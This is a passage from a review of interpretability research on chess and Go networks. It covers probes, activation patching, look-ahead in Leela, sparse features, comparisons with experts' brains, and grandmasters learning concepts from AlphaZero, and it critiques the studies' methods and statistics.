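In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a chess network's early layers "think like humans" and its late layers "think like aliens". They probed the largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues, which has 18 layers, for six concepts, including control of the centre, open lines and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In layers 2 to 5, a linear probe could correctly tell whether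 a position illustrated a concept 70–85% of the time. By layer 15, its accuracy had dropped to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The decline may be real, but it doesn't establish this conclusion. Suppose a master counts the attackers and defenders of a square, decides that a knight will be safe there, and then considers what the knight could do next. The master no longer needs the count and can forget it. A network that used human concepts as intermediate steps could show the same decline.

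A concept can also become harder for a linear probe to read while the network still encodes the information. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a small network trained to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. By the end of training, it rebuilt positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the board. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from those numbers whether White had a queen, while a small neural network used as a probe did not.

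Lomasov and colleagues' probe design raises a further doubt. The network's input is a position followed by a move, and two of their three types of probe used only the activations at the move's place in the sequence. Some of the concepts are closely tied to moves. If the move is a pawn advance on the f-file, a probe in an early layer might detect "advancement of f/g/h pawns" from the move alone. By layer 15, the network needs that part of the sequence to estimate how good the move is, so the move itself may well be harder to read from the activations there.

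Lomasov and colleagues report no raw-input control, which would show how much of the early accuracy came from the move. Their third type of probe used the whole sequence and also became less accurate with depth. That is better evidence of fading, but even at its best, this probe did much worse than the others. It may fail in late layers because it is too weak to find the concept.

In other networks, some human concepts became easier to read in deeper layers. These included mate threats in AlphaZero and patterns that decided the next move in a Hex network. Many concepts also became easier to read as AlphaZero grew stronger during training, although material imbalance later became harder to read in its deeper layers. The evidence fits better with the idea that each layer keeps the information later layers use than with a general drift away from human concepts.

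In a second test, Lomasov and colleagues applied probes trained on standard chess to unfamiliar positions from Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order and memorised openings are useless. They had strong players label 240 of these positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the results for the most accurate type of probe, which uses a sparse direction to separate positions with the concept from those without it.

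| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and take it as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. However, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe, with an average of 7.6. The probe in the table kept most of its accuracy above chance.

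The drop could also come from the probes, even if the network represents knight outposts the same way in Chess960. The probes were trained on standard positions, so they may have relied on features that often accompany an outpost there but not in Chess960. Training new probes on Chess960 positions should help settle this, and these probes often scored even lower. But they had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from, which is very few for a probe that uses over a thousand activations.

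The network plays much worse at Chess960, so it probably depends on familiar positions to some extent. Masters' memory for chess positions also depends on familiar patterns, so this wouldn't make the network unlike human experts. A fair comparison would measure how much worse human experts recognize the same six concepts in Chess960.

If a concept disappears in later layers, the network may have departed from human ideas, or it may have already used the concept as an intermediate result. To tell which, researchers would have to change the concept's early representation and see whether the move changes. If weakening the signal for a knight outpost made the network less likely to put a knight there, the signal's disappearance in later layers would not be evidence that the network had departed from human ideas.

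### Networks and players' brains

Brain imaging allows a comparison that doesn't depend on Stockfish's definitions. Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, scanned 20 experts and 13 novices while they looked at 40 chess positions and judged whether each was better than the one before. The researchers then tried to use patterns of brain activity to identify what kind of position a person was looking at.

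They also built a two-part network. The first part converted pictures of chessboards into piece locations, and the second, of the AlphaZero type, evaluated the resulting position. They measured how differently each layer responded to each pair of boards, then compared these differences with differences in the boards' appearance, number of pieces and Stockfish evaluation.

The network's early layers mostly reflected appearance, and later ones increasingly reflected the evaluation. In experts' brains, regions at the back mainly carried visual information, while regions further forward carried information about strategy. Costantino and colleagues see a parallel between the two, but they don't report a direct match between particular layers and brain regions. The network also had to process a picture before it could evaluate the position, so the progression from appearance to evaluation was built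 into its design. AlphaZero and Leela receive the piece locations directly and have no such visual stage.

Costantino and colleagues compared the errors that human players and networks made on the same 40 boards. Experts' errors were more similar to Leela's than to those of the weaker AlphaZero-type network, while novices' errors were closer to the weaker network's. They suggest that Leela's long training without human examples may explain this. Skill is a simpler explanation, because two players who get nearly every board right will have similar records of errors even if they reached their answers in different ways.

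A follow-up, *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts* (Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck, 2025), made a more precise comparison in 20 experts and 20 novices. It paired each checkmate with a nearly identical board on which a change to one pawn prevented the mate. Brain activity reflected the boards' visual similarity about equally in both groups, but it distinguished mates from non-mates more strongly in experts. Experts' activity also varied along fewer independent dimensions in most brain regions, which the researchers interpret as a more compact representation of the position.

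The study did not include a network, but researchers could run Leela on the same 40 positions, measure how differently each layer responds to each pair, and compare the results with those from the experts' brains. The paired boards would be especially informative because they are almost identical, but a single pawn makes one a win and the other an ordinary position.

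## Tracing how a chess network arrives at a move

To find out what information a network uses, rather than just what a probe can read from it, researchers change some activations partway through the computation and run the remaining layers as usual. If the probability of the move changes, the altered activations influenced it.

### Changing a network while it runs

The simplest change, ablation, sets an activation or an attention weight to zero. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to strengthen or weaken a signal. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another position.

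Patching uses a corrupted copy of the position, usually with one piece added, moved or removed so that the best move no longer works. The researcher runs the network on both boards and saves the activations, then runs it on the original board again, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the corrupted board. If the best move's probability drops sharply, the network needed information held at that square in that layer.

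Patching shows where the network keeps the relevant information at each stage, which removing a piece from the board does not. That information may be at a square some distance from the piece.

Researchers often measure the effect in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the move. A fall of 1.88 lowers a 50% probability to 13%, but a 90% probability only to 58%.

### Looking ahead without search

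Jenner and colleagues used these methods to test whether Leela's network takes future moves into account in a single pass. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much smaller network to discard the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

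The small network also helped to choose the corrupted boards. Each differed from the original by a single piece, a change that made Leela rate the best move much lower but hardly affected the small network's rating. This ruled out obvious changes, such as a new pawn attacking the square where the moving piece would land.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the square where the two boards differed. In the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, which the rook had not yet reached, and in the late layers it was at g6.

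The same pattern held across the dataset. Patching the destination square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Attention heads appear to carry this information between squares. In one head in layer 12, zeroing the single weight that links the destinations of the first and third moves lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also identified 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with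 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the weight in layer 12 no longer stood out.

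Patching can score empty squares, so it reveals a similarity between Leela and the experts in Küchelmann's study, who looked at such squares more than weaker players did. In the example above, Leela's choice of move depends on its activations for an empty square.

Leela may differ from human masters in how it treats the opponent's reply. A master calculating this line would consider Black's capture before the rook move, but patching the destination of the second move had little effect on Leela. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found little effect from patching the second and fourth moves in longer puzzles. Probes could still read information about the opponent's moves, so the network may use it in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

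Cruz also found that the fifth move affects Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, with weaker signs that the seventh does too. The mechanism depends heavily on the position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, especially if the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves end on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

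In another experiment, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two moves about equal probability. Patching the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, so the network weighs more than one continuation. Cruz concludes that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the last layers override

The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead signals were still present but somewhat weaker. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output was higher after the winning move than after the move it played.

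The winning move usually looked risky, as 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safe moves. To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish's hand-written formula. The steered network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

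Caution probably explains part of the failure, but steering did more than recover solutions that the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so almost any push towards aggression could raise the score. Steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

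These failures occur when the network plays without search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so Leela would usually find the sacrifice with search.

### Splitting the computation into features

Patching requires the researcher to guess which squares or heads to examine. Lin and colleagues instead tried to break the whole computation of a newer Leela network into simple parts. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second set of components to imitate each layer using many possible signals, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

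For the feed-forward layers, which process each square separately, the imitation has two steps:

**z** = TopK(*W*_E **x** + **b**_E)

**ŷ** = *W*_D **z** + **b**_D

Here **x** is the list of activations on one square that the layer takes as input. The first step computes the strengths of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step adds up the contributions of the active features to approximate the layer's output, **ŷ**. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants **b** to make this approximation as close as possible.

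Attention needs a different method because it moves information between squares. The strength of an attention feature on square *i* is

*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (**w** · **x**ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢⱼ is an attention weight and **w** picks out one kind of information on square *j*. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed. A feature on h7 might, for example, draw most of its strength from a bishop on d3.

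Lin and colleagues trained these components on 800 million squares, the equivalent of 12.5 million positions. The components accounted for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, but for the middle attention layers they were less accurate than elsewhere. Some of the computation is therefore missing from the features. To limit this problem, the researchers carried out their interventions in the original network:

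**h̃** = **h** + *α* *a* **W**

Here **h** is the original list of activations, *a* is the feature's strength and **W** is its contribution. Setting *α* to −1 removes the feature and leaves everything else in that layer unchanged.

### Checking what a feature means

People can easily mistake a feature for a chess idea after seeing a few striking examples. To reduce this risk, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of their selected features and had a computer check it. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active.

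| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Square that an enemy rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square from which an enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

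Low recall is not necessarily a fault, because a feature may represent a narrower idea than the rule. Low precision is more serious. The proposed meaning of the feature in the last row of the table is checkmate, but a third of the squares fail even a looser rule that tests only whether the queen or rook can give check. The simple features are therefore well established, but the names of the tactical ones are approximate.

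Three players, the strongest rated above 2100, also scored the features for consistency from 1 to 5. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary units.

### The mate on h7 and the pawn on g2

Lin and colleagues used these features to study the position with the g2 pawn, where the network ranked a pawn capture on g7 above the queen's checkmate on h7. A queen capture on d7 was just below the mate, at 26.1%.

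Much of the computation made chess sense. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and because Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending that square. Three attention features carried the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. Another marked the squares the rook covered and was active on g7 but not on h7. The table shows how the mate's probability changed when the researchers altered these signals and those for the pawn on g2.

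| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's signal from d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Steer against the bishop features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook's signal to h7, as if the rook defended it | 9.3% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the signal for a pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Steer against the queen-exchange feature on h3 at double strength | 32.4% |

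A master would immediately recognise the roles of the bishop and the rook. Lin and colleagues argue that the g2 pawn has its effect because the network gives too much weight to defensive dependencies, meaning which pieces rely on others for protection. They call this "defensive fixation". With the pawn in place, they say, the network treats White's queen and king as safe and favours a cautious move.

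The pawn is relevant to the position because it guards the queen on h3. A master who saw the mate would not need to think about this, but one who missed it and considered exchanging queens would want to know whether White could recapture on h3.

To support their account, Lin and colleagues traced the effects of removing the signal for the pawn. A feature on h3 that responds to queen exchanges weakened by 37%. Its strength correlates with whether the player's queen is protected (0.52), so they infer that the network now treats the queen as unprotected and favors moving it. A second feature, which marks possible checks from an enemy rook or queen, moved from g2 to g7. That would make the pawn capture on g7 look more dangerous.

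Both steps are plausible, but they account for little of the change. Steering against the queen-exchange feature, even at double strength, raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn's signal had raised it by more than 60. Copying the check feature to g7 lowered the pawn capture's probability from 35.8% to 32.6%.

The network's raw scores, however, suggest that the pawn mattered mostly because it supported the alternatives to the mate. When the researchers removed the pawn, the mate's score rose by 1.55, while the pawn capture's score fell by 4.55 and the queen capture's by 3.37. If the network simply favored moving an unprotected queen, the queen capture should also have become more likely, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.6%. Some of this response may be sound chess, because moves that don't end the game could be much worse for White without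 the pawn.

The network rarely overlooks a mate in one, and solved 99.6% of 20,000 such puzzles. If the pawn capture in this position also wins, training doesn't penalize the network for preferring it, because the reward depends on the result of the game and not on how quickly it ends.

### Candidate moves in parallel

Lin and colleagues next asked whether the network uses the same features for different candidate moves. In each position, they took the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves. If *A* and *B* are these two sets, their overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

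*O* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The average overlap was 7.05%, so the two moves shared about 13 of each move's 100 features. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when it was undecided. Two moves by the same piece overlapped the most, at 13.7%.

The features behind one move also influenced each other far more than they influenced the features behind the rival move. In the positions with a strong preference, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the rival move by 1.8%.

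A master who calculates works through one continuation at a time, and may return to the first move after finding a problem with the second. Leela's network assesses all the legal moves in one pass and, by this measure, along largely separate routes. This difference is partly a result of design, because the network has to output a score for every move at once.

A single pass through the network would be closer to a master's first impression of a position than to the master's calculation. Experts look at the relevant part of the board before they could have calculated much, and nobody knows how many moves they weigh at that stage. Leela's search follows one continuation after another, so it is more like a master's calculation than the network is.

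The routes may also be less separate than the overlap figure suggests. The three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 are nearly the same signal in different layers, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. Two moves could therefore depend on the same fact about the bishop through different features, and this would not be measured as overlap.

### Why influence gathers on two squares

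In the early layers, the features that influence a move are spread across many squares. In later layers, they are concentrated on the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to, and by the last layer, nearly all the influence comes from those two.

This may look like a network gradually focusing its attention, but its output layer makes the result almost inevitable. Monroe and colleagues describe an output layer of this kind, in which the score for a move is

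score(start → end) = **q**_start · **k**_end / √*d*

Here **q** and **k** are lists of *d* numbers computed from the final activations on the start and end squares. No other square contributes to the move's own score at this point. If a distant bishop makes the move work, earlier layers must have carried that information to one of the two squares. This design also explains why patching the first move's destination had the largest effect in the late layers in Jenner's experiments.

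A network with a different output layer might not show this pattern, even if it chose the same moves for the same reasons. A map of influence in Leela's last layers would always highlight the move's start and end squares, which Le Louedec and colleagues also built into their artificial gaze maps. The influence map would therefore seem to match human players' gaze whether or not the network resembled them.

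### Networks that imitate people

Monroe and colleagues used their Chessformer design in both Leela and Maia-3. One version became the network in Leela. Another, Maia-3, learned to predict the moves people played in fast games on Lichess, given both players' ratings. The largest Maia-3 network predicted 57.1% of human moves in a standard test. Because Leela's network and Maia-3 share a design, comparing them can help show which parts of Leela's computation come from training for strength.

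Monroe and colleagues also extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3. Many correspond to familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. These features are most active on the squares involved in the tactic. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary. Lin and colleagues found features for comparable tactics in Leela, so both kinds of training seem to produce some features that a chess player can name.

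A label for what part of a network does can be wrong even when an intervention supports it. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (Litman, 2026) studied the smallest Maia-3 network in positions where a knight could fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. Ablating one attention head stopped the fork from being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. Ablating any other head in that layer did so in at most 11, so the first head looked like a fork detector.

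But every position in that test involved a knight move. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman tested pawn forks, and ablating the head barely affected them. He then tested knight moves that weren't forks. The head supported good ones and suppressed bad ones, and it suppressed aimless moves almost three times as strongly as bad attacking moves. Litman now describes it as a "knight move auditor". The first experiment correctly showed that the head influenced knight forks, but it couldn't show what else the head did.

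Litman compares this to de Groot's work on how masters quickly dismiss bad moves, but acknowledges that the mechanisms may differ. Even if Maia-3 imitated human moves perfectly, that wouldn't show whether the mechanisms were the same, because it learned from the moves people played, not from what they considered or where they looked.

Maia-3 does allow an experiment that would be impossible with human players, which is to change the skill level and nothing else. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating input of a medium-sized Maia-3 network from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each step, he ablated each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in a move's score. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

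depth = Σ (layer × |change in score|) / Σ |change in score|

At the higher rating setting, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by between 0.52 and 0.55 layers. An early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contribution of two later heads grew to 30% of the total effect on knight forks. The higher setting appears to add specialised computation to a shared base.

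As the rating rose, the heads that affected blunders also lay 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though blunders became less probable. The shift was therefore not simply a sign of growing confidence in good moves.

Litman points out that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The network's use of deeper layers seems similar, but a layer doesn't correspond to a move, and his puzzle results are evidence against a close parallel. Compared with the best alternative in the same position, the solution shifted 0.15 layers deeper for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the deeper layers were mainly for looking further ahead, the solutions to longer mates should have shifted the most.

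## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Most features researchers have named in chess networks represent ideas players already had, such as forks and pins. A strong network may also use ideas that no player has named, and researchers who start from existing chess vocabulary will miss them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

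They picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, *H* and *M*. Concepts such as king safety belong to both. *H* − *M* is the knowledge found only in people, and *M* − *H* is the knowledge found only in the machine. Their example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

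A program can also win by calculating more positions than a person could, but Schut and colleagues leave that advantage out of *M* − *H*. They do include new ways of combining familiar ideas, so a concept can count as machine-only even if a grandmaster knows all of its parts.

### Finding a concept without a name

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find concepts that nobody had defined, which linear probes can't do. From any position, the search produces a line of moves that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, the concept should be more present along that line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights, **v**, that solves

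minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations in one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line, and *T* is the length of the line. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the total size of the weights, keeps **v** sparse. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so a working version has to exclude that solution. For example, if a plan gradually makes White's pieces more active, **v** might pick out activations that track piece activity. When AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

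The researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which rules out more possible directions. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, they started from positions where two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

One position gives far fewer comparisons than the 16,384 activations in a layer, so many directions will separate the preferred line from the rejected ones by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if another network could learn from it. They collected more positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these prototypes. The student network was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They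 trained it to copy the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes from the remaining concepts improved students' play on the test positions as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. The prototypes may simply be good teaching material, so this test doesn't establish that each set illustrates one distinct idea.

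### What human games leave out

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They measured the rank of each set of activations, the number of independent directions needed to describe it, and used it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. In a later layer that feeds the policy, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544.

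They then scored each concept by how well directions from the two collections could reproduce it:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ *β*ᵢ **h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ *γ*ᵢ **a**ᵢ‖²

The **h**ᵢ are the main directions in the activations from human games, the **a**ᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ are the multiples that fit best. A positive score means AlphaZero's games express the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of those that passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

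The gap in rank could come from different kinds of position in the two collections, rather than from a difference in what the players knew. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the raw inputs had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones. They would expect AlphaZero's input rank to be higher too if its positions were more varied.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose one collection has two positions, one with a white knight on f5 and the other with a black pawn on h6. A second collection has those two positions and a third with both pieces. Counting only these two pieces, the input rank is 2 for both collections. But if the network has a unit that responds only when both pieces are present, the rank of its activations is 2 for the first collection and 3 for the second. The network has learned the same things in both cases, so the gap comes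 from the different combinations of pieces in the collections.

The input rank may also be close to its maximum. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 combinations, or 736 without pawns on the first and last rows, where they can't stand. Almost any large collection of games would probably come near that number. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, also reports that AlphaZero's games began from set openings, which is another reason for the positions to differ. Comparing two collections of human games that began from different openings would be a useful check. If their ranks also differed by 5%, the gap between AlphaZero and the grandmasters would mean little.

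The novelty score has a related problem. The researchers extracted the concepts from positions in AlphaZero's games, which gives directions from those games an advantage in reproducing them. Extracting concepts from human games in the same way and scoring those would show how large this advantage is. Games also record only the moves played, so they don't show ideas that a grandmaster knows but rejects or never gets the chance to use. The filter therefore finds concepts that are rarer in human games, but people may still know them.

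### The queen that leaves the attack

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Schut and colleagues expect most players to continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 so that White can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but by AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

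Players know how to regroup their pieces and how to switch play from one side of the board to the other. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people differ from AlphaZero in when they think of doing so. Experience gives people fixed expectations about which concepts apply in which positions, such as attacking when a king is exposed. AlphaZero formed its own links between positions and concepts. It puts less weight on material than people do and more readily switches play to the other side of the board. The researchers add that people may also have different goals, since a person can choose a move to exploit a tired or weaker opponent.

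If the conjecture is right, AlphaZero and a master could have much the same concepts and still attend to different parts of the board. The Einstellung effect, in which a good first idea hides a better one, would produce similar observable behavior. Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations. Players who had learned the concept should look at the queen's side early in new positions of this kind, before calculating why the attack falls short.

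In another prototype, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, tempting Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, normally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together valued at six. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but is lost if the pawn has not moved there. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but few players would do it here to prepare a queen sacrifice.

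### Four grandmasters

The four players had all held the title of world champion in some form, and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each received three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, and the study had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
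3. The player chose a move in new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The players saw only moves, without verbal explanations. According to the preprint, they had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third, which they completed at home.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
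|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of only 6 points for the fourth player, apparently because they divided both scores by 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

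That is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but the correct figure must be at least about 0.32, because scores change by whole puzzles and no set of 13 changes with this total and this mix of rises and falls has a smaller one. Even with a standard error of 0.32, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much less decisive than it would be with 0.12. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

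### Practice, priming and the same move

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no player spent the second phase studying unrelated AlphaZero games or just solving more puzzles. Some of the grandmasters' gains could therefore have come from ordinary practice with this type of puzzle.

Priming could also explain some of the improvement, as the paper acknowledges. A player who has just seen a dozen quiet, surprising solutions may start to distrust the natural move in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues think that players this experienced already look for surprising ideas and are harder to prime. That may be true, but the first player went from none right to five, and a general hint to distrust the natural move could account for some of that gain. A simple control would be to teach a player one concept and test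 them on both that concept and another. Priming would raise both scores, while learning the concept should mostly raise the first.

A player can choose the same move as AlphaZero for a different reason. The preprint describes a partial safeguard, in which the researchers marked a correct move wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This makes the scores more meaningful than a count of matching moves, but it depends on someone's judgement of a free-form explanation. The preprint also says that the researchers did not restrict the puzzles to positions with a single best move, so a grandmaster could lose credit for a move as good as AlphaZero's, and could gain credit in the third phase by learning which of several good moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

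It is also hard to say what the shared concept was. The puzzle with the bishop on g5 is grouped under the same concept as one in which White moves the queen to d2 and later advances a pawn to b4, in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two may not be clear. Their graph of links to human concepts associated it with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which describe many plans. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before and two of four after, and called the idea useful but "not natural".

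*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether someone has learned a machine's concept. The person predicts whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in new positions, and the researcher compares those predictions with the machine's values. The grandmasters would have to pick out which new positions show the same concept as the Qc1 example. If the positions without the concept also had surprising solutions, a player who had only learned to prefer surprising moves should do no better than chance.

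*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) is more confident about the results, describing the concepts as "alien, but learnable". It mainly argues that people need new words for such concepts because human and machine categories differ. Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples instead of words. That was sensible, since any description in familiar terms would make a new idea look like an old one, but it leaves both the grandmasters and the researchers without an independent way to say what was learned.

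### A machine's strategy with human-only controls

A later experiment included the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, gave 1,155 people puzzles in which they collected points by making ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

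The researchers divided people into 30 populations of five generations. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each later player chose a teacher from the previous generation based on scores, without knowing whether the teacher was a person or a machine. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and in nine of those, every later generation kept it.

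Practice can't explain the difference, because the human-only groups practised too. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players also described the strategy in writing, although nobody would read their descriptions before playing. Every network was new, so these players had evidently learned a rule and not just a sequence of moves.

The rule, however, fits in one sentence, and its benefit shows in the score immediately. The chess concepts are hard to describe, even for the people who found them, and their benefit may appear only after many moves. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if they can learn it, pass it on and see that it works. Grandmasters may be able to learn the Qc1 concept, but nobody has tested whether one could teach it to another player.

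### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs, and their games provide much more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo considered best. A smaller difference indicated a better human move.

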